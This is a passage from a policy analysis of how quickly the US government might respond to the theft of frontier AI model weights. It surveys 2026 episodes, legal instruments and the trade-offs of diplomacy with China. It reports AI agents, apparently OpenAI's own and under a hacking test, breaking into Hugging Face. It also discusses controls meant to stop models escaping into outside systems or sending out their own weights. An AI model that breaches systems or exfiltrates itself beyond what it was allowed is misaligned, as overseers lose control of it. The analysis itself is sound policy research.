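A licence requirement doesn't hinder someone who breaks in and copies the file. The only part of the order relevant to theft was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, which reduced the number of people who could have leaked something. The ban was crude because it excluded people by nationality, whether or not they needed access, and let every American employee keep theirs. The government dropped the ban after two weeks.

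The order did not keep the models' abilities from China for long either. Lutnick had acted to keep the models away from Chinese military intelligence, but according to the September advisory, the Chinese company Moonshot AI extracted "significant" amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. It did this through fraudulent or resold accounts. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot must have extracted the data in those three days or in the ten weeks before the agencies published the advisory.

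### A request that worked like an order

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June and told officials who they were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls these partners "government-approved". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that he had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

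The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't volunteer. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After June, the government's voluntary requests carried a threat that they hadn't carried in April.

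Officials who had just learned of a theft could use the same threat to get a company to harden its systems, perhaps without mentioning what had happened to Fable 5. The company would probably agree within days. However, relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense had put it on a national security blacklist. Some observers suspected that Anthropic received an order because of these bad relations. If they are right, a company on better terms with the White House might get a gentler and slower response.

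### Rogue agents and the White House Accord

In mid-July, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its August technical report. They had been undergoing a test of their hacking abilities. More reports of break-ins by AI systems followed over the summer.

The White House responded on 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promise internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court could enforce it. The attack was not the only reason for the Accord, so 11 weeks is only a rough measure of how quickly the government responded.

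Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies present were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to CNA (2026), which lists what they agreed:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways" |
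| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

These milestones all concern what a company's own models might do, not theft, and an auditor could approve every one of them at a company whose weights a foreign state had already copied. Restrictions on outgoing traffic that keep a model from reaching outside systems, and so from sending out its own weights, would also hinder a human thief. But monitoring designed to catch a misbehaving model may not detect a spy using an employee's password.

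If the companies keep to the schedule, minimum standards will be in place more than six months after the attack. The incidents were public and embarrassing, and the companies had their own reasons to prevent more of them, but the only duties that followed were ones they chose to accept.

### Help for companies that want it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is the measure closest to securing model weights, but it has received less attention than the others. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One paragraph gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect the country's most advanced AI.

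Under these partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks with the companies, help vet staff, and improve the physical and digital security of data centres. They may also support research that companies can't undertake alone. This covers much of what RAND and the security professionals Dean polled thought companies would need from the government to reach SL5, so someone in the White House evidently understood the problem months before any confirmed theft.

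But companies can decline to take part. The memorandum also sets no required level of security and no date for reaching one, and it provides no money, since everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates. Partnerships were due by 3 October, about eight months after the companies' disclosures about distillation, and a partnership is only the start of the work. Agencies don't have to announce the partnerships, so outsiders may not know whether the agencies met the deadline.

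The memorandum describes the technical support as similar to what the government already gives defence contractors. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center, which is to run the partnerships, is part of a larger centre that does this work for contractors. That experience is useful, but many contractors could get such support for years and still failed to apply basic protections.

Two other paragraphs could save time after a theft. One gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for high-security computing facilities, and the other gave them 120 days to propose methods for verifying that AI systems meet high-security requirements. Both are meant for the government's own use of AI, but if the work is good, inspectors could use the same verification methods at a private company.

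### China's measures

China has also begun to protect its AI. Press reports in July 2026 described a national security law against the theft of AI, and in October the government proposed export restrictions. No theft of a Chinese frontier model by another state had been publicly confirmed by then, so the government was either acting before any such theft or responding to something it had not disclosed.

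These measures partly fit Dean's forecast that Chinese security will improve without a theft to prompt it, but they are legal rather than technical. A law against theft lets prosecutors charge thieves and may deter insiders, and an export restriction limits what a company may legally send abroad. A company could obey both and still be easy for the NSA to steal from. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so only their methods and unreleased models are left to steal.

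The evidence here is too limited to measure how fast Beijing would respond once a theft was discovered. Beijing can give its companies direct instructions, so it might not need a new law, and foreigners might never see the instructions.

### What the four episodes imply for a theft

| Episode | Discovery to first high-level action | Binding duty on AI companies | Evidence of better-protected weights |
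|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | At least 2 months, from the companies' disclosures to NSTM-4 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview | About 2 months, to Executive Order 14409 | None; the review framework is voluntary | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days from launch | Immediate; lifted after 18 days | None; the order concerned access |
| Hugging Face attack | About 11 weeks, to the White House Accord | None; voluntary milestones for December and January | None |

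In all four episodes the White House or a cabinet secretary acted within three months of the trigger, measured from the companies' disclosures in the distillation case. A high-level order came within six months in only four of the seven older cases. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the present government, because NSTM-4 and the Accord were milder than most of the earlier orders and the same administration handled all four episodes. A different president might be slower or stricter. Still, the 2026 record suggests that Washington would very probably do something visible within six months of learning of a theft.

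The chance of a binding order is harder to judge. Only one of the four episodes, the June case, produced one, and the evidence behind it was weaker than in the distillation case, where officials had known for months who was responsible. The strength of the evidence evidently didn't decide whether the government issued an order. The June case differed because a single department could issue the order by letter without asking anyone else, and because the danger seemed immediate. The department will also be able to send such a letter after a theft, although the courts may narrow its power.

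Whether the danger seems immediate will depend on the theft. Lutnick acted on the risk that foreign military intelligence might get hold of a model. If China stole the weights, that would already have happened, and the same officials would be very unlikely to ignore it. But Lutnick thought his order could still prevent the harm he feared, whereas no order can recover stolen weights. Officials might see a theft more as they saw distillation, as a loss to protest and investigate, unless someone persuades them that the next model is in danger.

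The lack of progress on protecting weights is weaker evidence than it seems of how the government would respond to a theft, because no theft had been confirmed. Governments often neglect a risk until it materialises, and might then spend heavily a week later. But the distillation campaigns were a partial test of how the government responds to an actual threat. China-based companies were taking valuable abilities from American developers, probably with Beijing's knowledge. US agencies called this a threat to American technological leadership, but responded only with advice.

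A shutdown also suits a government in a hurry better than security hardening does. Anthropic could comply with Lutnick's letter within hours, and any official could confirm it by trying to log in. An order to reach SL5 would only start the work, which nobody could verify from outside. The June episode is therefore useful evidence of how soon the government might act, but it provides almost no evidence of when the companies would finish hardening.

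Officials might try to keep a company's next model off the market until its security was good enough. That would give the company a strong reason to improve security quickly, but it would not protect the model in the meantime, because a thief could copy the weights as soon as training ended, even if no customer was allowed to use them.

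## What would speed or slow the decision

The US government can act within days, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026. Whether it would act that fast after a theft depends on what officials expect to gain and lose. Tightening security quickly could protect the next model, but it could also disrupt the next summit with China, delay the companies' research and expose a spy.

### Publicity and alarm

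A theft that became public would probably bring a faster response, because Congress could demand one, as it did in the W88 case. Before a theft, members of Congress may not know enough about the AI companies to press for tighter security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit who thought many legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one AI company might be, by which he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the company.

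Publicity isn't always enough. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that in 2012 another House committee publicly warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural telephone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to pay to remove it. Customers could ignore the theft of a model just as easily. A president under public pressure may also prefer a visible response, such as sanctions, which he can announce the same day. Few people would notice new rules about who can open a file of model weights.

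Officials would be more alarmed if the stolen model had an obvious military or cyber use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports the NSA's warning that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data. The companies also hold lists of unrepaired software flaws that their models have found. Lohn told Congress's commission on China in April that there were thousands of these flaws and that they made the companies more tempting targets.

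This kind of alarm wouldn't necessarily make the companies more secure. If the thief could break encryption or exploit thousands of unrepaired flaws, the government's most urgent job would be to protect its own networks, along with banks and power stations. The NSA's specialists might spend the first months on that and leave the AI company to handle its own security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that frightening demonstrations or attacks would alarm the national security agencies and make even nationalisation thinkable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fairly clear warning of this kind, and it led to the voluntary White House Accord. A theft by a foreign state might alarm the agencies more, because stopping foreign spies is already their job.

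### Plans, people and preferences

If the government had a plan before the theft, officials wouldn't have to spend the first weeks working out who does what. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) supported a bill that would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook", including contingency plans, for protecting highly sensitive AI systems. With that playbook, officials could choose from measures that engineers had already checked.

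A plan is useful only if someone with authority wants to carry it out, and nobody with authority took up the 1990 recommendations for the nuclear laboratories. Arnold also points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, so a playbook would speed up the decision much more than the construction.

Disputes within the government have slowed preparation. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* blamed the delay on infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure AI risk. A theft might end some of these disputes, but it could also start a new one over which agency should have prevented it.

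Agencies are also short of people. According to Lohn, CISA has suffered from layoffs, uncertain leadership and repeated government shutdowns. But a staff shortage needn't delay the first order, since the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models with a single letter. A more likely result is an order that doesn't fit the company's systems or that nobody has time to enforce.

Doubts about who stole the model would delay punishment more than they would delay tighter security. The wish to protect an intelligence source could delay both. If only a few officials are allowed to know about the theft, they can't easily ask Congress for money or explain to other departments why the matter is urgent.

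The current administration also prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The June order suggests that the administration sets this preference aside when a foreign military might benefit from a model. Arnold thought a national security argument might also win over lawmakers who care about defence and would otherwise oppose regulation.

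### Whether the companies would cooperate

A company that asked for help could shorten the decision, because officials would not have to draft an order that the company might challenge in court. Anthropic has come close to asking. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in August that its protections were insufficient against state hackers using advanced methods and against sophisticated insiders. The company also said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level and that companies and governments had to cooperate on the problem.

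Gupta's article summarises a Financial Times investigation from early December, which found that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who now leads research at IAPS, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Dean had expected companies to tighten security on their own once their models began to speed up AI research, because a lead would then be worth more. He forecast a level of 3.3 for the leading American company's weights by December 2026, so the companies seem to be slightly behind his schedule.

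Part of the reason is that security makes research less convenient. Dean thought that in 2025 companies gained more from letting many employees work with the weights than they would have from restricting access. Speaking to Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected the government to give them at most "a slap on the wrist" for bad security, and that they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and other interviewees believed that executives simply underestimated foreign spies.

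A theft would change these calculations more for the company that lost its model than for its competitors. Stricter security would still slow research at a rival American company that had lost nothing, and that company might hope to overtake the victim while the victim rebuilt. Even a company that wanted to tighten its security might therefore wait for a rule that bound everyone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". A common rule would prevent them from gaining on one another by neglecting security, though they would all still worry about China.

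### Diplomacy with Beijing

The government's wish for good relations with China has already delayed measures that could have made AI companies safer. Alper (2026), in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, reported that the administration had shelved several security measures, including restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres. After a trade truce in October 2025, its leaders told the Commerce Department office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to two of her sources. Wendy Cutler, a former trade official, said that China could again restrict exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and that this threat "ties the president's hands".

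The government has also held back punishments that officials had approved. In June, Malay Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that the administration had not published Entity List additions approved by a government committee. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was holding off on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions.

The US and Chinese governments now have more to lose from a quarrel. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Beijing extended its side of the trade truce for only another two months, according to *China extends pause on US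 tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and a fourth meeting was due in December. If the US government had discovered a theft during those months, the next summit would have been at most about four months away.

Suspected espionage does not necessarily disrupt such meetings. In November The New York Times reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter when they met that month, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

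But diplomacy doesn't block every response. *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) found resistance to the thaw in Congress and within the administration, and Bessent said after the November meeting that the government would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. More importantly, hardening an American company doesn't punish anyone, so an administration that wanted to respond without spoiling a summit might quietly harden companies instead of imposing sanctions. Chinese hardware is an exception. Harris and Harris found that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Banning those components would hurt Chinese exporters, much as the restrictions that the administration shelved in February would have.

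### Hardening after the first theft

Some officials will object to slowing down an American company to protect a model that China already has. Rosen told the Financial Times that measures such as cutting systems off from outside networks would slow the companies' work on their models and make them less competitive. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". On that view, a president who slowed the companies after a theft would shrink the lead further.

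The main reason to tighten security after a theft is to protect the next model. In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the leading company's weights "perhaps only once", because the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal a model called Agent-2. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and China does not steal Agent-2's successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

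When a reader called it naive to assume there would be no second theft, one author conceded that another theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. His first reason for the choice was that he thought the company and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and, above all, slower to prepare. His second was that China was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another theft wouldn't be worth the higher cost.

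The quick fix is to close most of the data centre's fast internet connections. In the AI 2027 scenario, thieves copy Agent-2 in about 25 pieces, each from a different server, in under two hours. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes and would take more than three months to copy out with those connections closed. AI 2027 doesn't treat this as a reliable defence against a top-priority operation. It also relies on inspections of the data centres and on American spies to detect another attempt in advance.

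Another participant in the discussion had become less confident in limits on outgoing data, because companies were training smaller models and a thief might be able to compress the weights. If transferring ten terabytes takes 90 days, a one-terabyte version takes nine days at the same rate. He thought China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He also pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before the company reaches strong security, so a second theft would have given China two of them.

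The second reason is weaker than it looks, because two or three months bring more progress in AI 2027 than they did before AI sped up research. Agent-2 initially triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms, so two and a half months bring as much algorithmic progress as seven and a half did before. Later models speed it up much more. If the gap in ability is that large, a second theft would be worth considerable trouble to China. The first reason assumes that the government responds quickly, so the scenario can't also be evidence that it would.

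A rough calculation shows when hardening is worth its cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the thief has a 60 per cent chance of stealing the next model within a year, and that hardening would reduce this to 20 per cent. If a second theft would wipe out a lead of six months, hardening saves 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months of lead on average. If it slows research by 10 per cent for a year, it costs 1.2 months, which is a good bargain. At 25 per cent, it costs three months and is not worth it. The break-even point is

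**largest acceptable slowdown = (reduction in the chance of theft × months of lead at stake) ÷ 12**

which is 20 per cent in this example. The formula counts only the race, so it leaves out the harm that a thief could do with a model that breaks into computers or helps to design weapons. Including that harm would justify a larger slowdown.

Right after the first theft, there may be very little lead to protect, because both sides have the same best model. The lead grows again as the company improves on that model, so officials have good reason to start with the least burdensome measures, such as limits on outgoing data.

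### How much a small lead matters

If China can build an equally good model a few months later, stealing one saves it only those few months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models perform about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. According to a Stanford report cited by Axios, Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that openly release the weights of formidable systems.

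With the same invented chances of theft as before, the size of the lead determines how much slower research a government should accept:

| Months of lead at stake | Basis for the figure | Largest slowdown worth accepting for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | China's lag in AI 2027 after the theft | 8% |
| 4 | Epoch AI, open models against closed | 13% |
| 6.5 | 80,000 Hours, Chinese models against American | 22% |
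| 9 | Upper end of Sacks's estimate | 30% |

A government that believed the lowest figure would have little reason to impose strict security for the race alone. Harris and Harris go further, arguing that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose", because Chinese spies can take each advance as it appears. They see this as a reason to tighten security at once, but a sceptical official could accept their claim and conclude that spending on security would be a waste.

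These estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but a spy would probably want an unreleased one. The Cipher Brief's article treats unreleased models as the main target for Chinese hackers. In April Lohn made the same point about Mythos Preview, saying that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do because Anthropic had not made it generally available. If the best unreleased model is three months ahead of the best released one, a four-month lead becomes seven months, and the acceptable slowdown rises from 13 to 23 per cent. But China may have better unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

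The American lead may be small because Chinese developers have access to American models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from those models. If American companies stopped distillation, Chinese developers might fall further behind, and a stolen model would be worth more to them. The government would then need to protect the weights better than it does now.

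Computing power limits what the thief can do with the weights. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, so China could run fewer copies of a stolen model and would be slower to build on it. This limit matters less for espionage or hacking, where even a modest number of copies might find valuable software flaws.

China may also want American models less than Americans assume. Lohn describes Chinese developers as competing mainly to spread cheap, freely available models worldwide, and notes that Beijing blocks American AI services and fears hidden triggers in foreign models. He still believes China is trying to acquire the technology and has more reason to steal it as the models become useful in cyber operations. A Chinese intelligence service could use a stolen model for hacking even if the government would never allow it in schools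 or offices.

### Responses other than hardening

Sanctions would be the easiest response to announce, and the government would probably choose them if it knew which Chinese company had received the model and no important summit was near. The committee's unpublished additions to the Entity List suggest officials could name some companies within days. Cutting off a company's supply of American chips might also limit its use of the stolen model, though smugglers have already brought billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips into China, according to Lohn.

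Prosecution suits theft by an insider who is still in the United States. It may deter other employees and reveal how the thief worked, but it does little against hackers in Beijing. Arnold complains that the FBI's cases catch spies only after they have got in. Investigators may also want to delay tighter security to avoid warning the suspect.

Cyber retaliation would appeal to a government that feared its rival would soon gain a decisive advantage from the stolen model. In AI 2027, the president orders attacks on the Chinese company that has it. The attacks do no serious damage, because China has gathered 40 per cent of its AI computing power in one zone and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. One of the scenario's authors was very uncertain whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and said effective sabotage might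 have slowed both countries. Harris and Harris want any national AI project to include, from the start, operations that disrupt its rivals. A government that attacks Chinese data centres should expect attacks on its own, so it would still need to harden them.

Negotiation makes the most sense if the government wants to preserve the truce or fears that the rival will lose control of the stolen model. Lohn recalls some optimism after Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2015 that China might give up hacking for commercial gain, but he hears less of that optimism now. The new channel for serious AI incidents could help if a stolen model began to misbehave, and Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should keep AI under human control. But no agreement could assure the United States that China had deleted every copy.

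Officials might also conceal the theft, especially if they had learned of it from a valuable source or a summit was weeks away. The company would often welcome this, since customers and investors wouldn't learn that its main asset had been stolen. The government could still tighten security in secret, but it could also hide inaction more easily. The secret may not last, because dozens of engineers and officials could know about the theft. If one of them told a journalist, the government would have to explain what it had done since learning of it.

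## What a government could order, fund or offer

The US government can act within days to stop an AI company from doing something, but it has few ways to make one build anything. President Trump claimed on 14 September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. That is roughly true for switching a model off, but no statute expressly allows an official to order a private developer to reach SL5. Government lawyers would have to base such an order on a combination of laws about exports, sanctions, weapons production and procurement.

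The table lists the main instruments, starting with those that could have an effect soonest. The times are rough estimates based on past uses of similar powers.

| Instrument | Who signs | What it can require | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | An agency and the company | Nothing | Hours to days |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get the weights or use the model | Days |
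| Emergency economic powers | President, then Treasury or Commerce | A freeze on the thief's assets; bans on foreign equipment | Days for sanctions, about a year for equipment |
| Defense Production Act | President, or a department acting for him | Information; priority for defence orders | Two weeks to three months |
| Contract conditions | The agency that buys the model | Security terms, if the company wants the business | Weeks to months |
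| New law | Congress and the president | Almost anything the Constitution permits | Two months at the very best |
| Takeover | President, almost certainly with Congress | Control of the company or project | Months, plus litigation |
| Government-owned data centre | Defense or Energy Department | Nothing, unless the company moves in | Years |

### Help that a company accepts

The government needs no special power to help a company that consents. Under federal wiretap law, the owner of a network can let investigators monitor an intruder's communications on it. Within hours of a call from the company's lawyers, FBI agents could therefore start searching the network, with technical help from the NSA, for intruders who have got past its alarms.

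The government could also look for spies inside the company. In late 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee who had allegedly hidden a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he didn't say a foreign state was behind it. The FBI could sweep a company's offices for such devices, but it would need a warrant or the company's permission. Clayton's group has set up a committee on reporting and response, which could save some time if it decides in advance whom a company should call.

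Intelligence is harder to share. An agency can give someone temporary access to secrets before finishing a background investigation, so a few executives could learn the details in the first week, but a full investigation usually takes months. Normally, only American citizens can hold a clearance, and many engineers and researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals. In the other direction, a 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of an attack with the government. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then restored it only briefly, so a company's lawyers would have to check whether it was in force.

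The bill for an NSA "playbook" that Arnold supported would make this help more substantial. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) announced the bill in June 2025, and Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have introduced a Senate version. According to PolicyRisk's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, the NSA would write an unclassified edition for private developers and identify the parts of a model, and the insights behind it, whose theft would most help an adversary. Because that edition would be unclassified, engineers without a clearance could use the list right away.

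A company can refuse all of this or end it at any time. The government's power to enter a network uninvited is narrow. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of private mail servers in the United States, in many cases before the owners knew about it. The agents removed the malicious code but didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, and the warrant didn't require the owners to fix it.

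### Export controls on weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect on receipt. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026.

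A letter of this kind can prohibit things but can't order a company to improve its security. The department could seek those improvements through licence conditions. It could require a licence for every foreign employee who works with the weights, and grant it only if the company limits outgoing traffic, keeps better logs and lets inspectors in. A company that depended on those employees would have a strong reason to agree. It could also avoid the conditions by taking the employees off the work, which would lose it researchers without necessarily making the weights any safer from hackers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for intermediate options after the June episode, and licence conditions are the closest thing to that in export law.

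A company would find such a letter hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts the department's export decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary court review. A company could still argue that the department had gone beyond the act or violated the Constitution. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights differ from source code because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. No appeals court seems to have decided whether they count as speech.

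In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the department also issued a general rule on weights. It required licences worldwide for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and not enforce it.

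Officials could reissue the part on weights within weeks, because the text exists and the department doesn't have to ask for comments first. But the rule governed where weights could go. It set security conditions for foreign data centres that wanted standing permission to receive large numbers of American chips, and it required little of an American company that kept its weights in California. After a theft, someone would have to add security requirements for American sites, which would be harder than reissuing the existing text.

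### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president wouldn't need a new declaration to punish the theft of a model, because President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking in 2015 that explicitly covered the theft of trade secrets, and his successors have kept it in force. The Treasury could freeze the assets of a Chinese company that had received the weights as soon as officials had assembled the evidence.

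The government's power to secure an American company is much weaker. Under a separate emergency that Trump declared in 2019, the Commerce Department can ban Chinese technology it considers a security risk, so it could order American data centres to stop buying certain Chinese components. That would close one route for a thief, but not quickly. When the department used this power against Chinese software and hardware in cars, more than ten months passed between the first public notice and the final rule.

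The act wouldn't obviously cover an order to vet staff or rebuild a server room, because such an order concerns an American company's dealings with its own people and property. Government lawyers might reply that foreigners own shares in the large AI companies and so have an interest in nearly everything those companies do. That reading would let the president regulate almost any big American business by declaring an emergency, and judges have rejected less sweeping readings of the act. In 2020 two courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of information. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs.

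### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and three of its original seven titles are still in use. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents have used it for civilian goods such as baby formula. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so anyone planning to rely on the act would first need to check its current expiry date.

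**Title I**, on priorities and allocations, lets an official mark a contract as a "rated order", which the supplier must accept if it can and fill before its other work. The supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to reply, but in an emergency it may have only hours. The act also protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. If an AI company wanted to harden its data centre and couldn't get network equipment or building materials for months, a rated order could move it to the front of the queue.

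Using title I against an unwilling AI company would be much more contentious. The Defense Department could place a rated order for a frontier model that requires the company to keep every copy of the weights at SL5. The best argument for this is the text of the act, which covers services as well as goods and allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. He might, for example, allocate scarce chips only to data centres that met a security standard.

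The argument against using title I of the Defense Production Act to order tighter security is that Congress wrote it to decide who gets goods first, not how a company must run its business. The regulations also let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. Nobody sells access to a frontier model at SL5, so an order with a more demanding security specification would be easier to refuse. Judges have also become reluctant to read sweeping economic powers into old, general wording. In February 2026 the Defense Department reportedly threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its models on the military's terms. It blacklisted the company instead, and the courts never had to decide whether the act went that far.

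A company that wilfully disobeys title I faces a criminal fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for an AI developer. Its executives would worry more about the possible year in prison and about an injunction.

**Title III** lets the president make loans and purchases to expand production that the country needs, and install government-owned equipment in privately owned industrial facilities. That might include monitoring hardware or secure servers at an AI company, if a data centre counts as an industrial facility. For larger projects he normally has to notify Congress and wait 30 days, though he can waive this in a national emergency. Money is the limit, because Congress usually gives the programme hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. Even the $10 billion in the 2021 pandemic relief law was less than a tenth of the budget that the November 2024 poll asked about.

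**Title VII** lets the government demand information, a power it has already used on AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to start reporting within 90 days on their training, their ownership of model weights and the physical and digital measures protecting those weights. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. After a theft, a president could issue the same demand with a much shorter deadline to learn how exposed the other companies were. However, the companies would be describing their own security, and the demand would not require them to improve poor defences.

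Title VII also lets competitors make agreements in the national interest and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. AI companies could use such an agreement to set common security measures and share what they knew about the thief, which would answer some of the legal doubts that Meserole raised with Congress. These agreements take time to arrange. During the pandemic, the government began using the act in March 2020 but did not have an agreement on medical supplies in place until August.

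On balance, the act would do far more for a company that wanted to harden quickly than against one that didn't.

### Why CISA cannot simply issue a directive

CISA can order federal agencies to disconnect a piece of software by the next day, as it did after the SolarWinds breach, but it can't order OpenAI or Google to do the same. Its power comes from a 2014 law, extended in 2015, on the security of the government's own information systems. The law puts the Department of Homeland Security, which CISA is part of, in charge of protecting civilian agencies' systems. CISA can't give these orders to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

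Congress has generally wanted CISA to be a partner for private companies, on the theory that they will share more with an agency that can't punish them. CISA did once enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants, but Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023. The TSA could issue orders to Colonial Pipeline and its competitors because a separate law gives it authority over transport security, including pipelines, but no agency has similar legal authority over AI developers.

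CISA could still put indirect pressure on a company. In September 2017 its parent department issued a directive requiring agencies to find products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and begin removing them within 90 days. A similar directive could require agencies to stop using a company's models until it fixed its security. The company could refuse to make the fixes if it was willing to lose its civilian government customers.

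### Contracts, clearances and electricity

Purchasing works the same way, but officials can ask for more. Without new legal authority, an agency can refuse to sign or renew a contract unless the company accepts specific security terms. The Defense Department can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the normal procurement rules and can be concluded in weeks. In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress told the department to develop physical and digital security standards for the AI systems it buys, so some of the terms may already exist.

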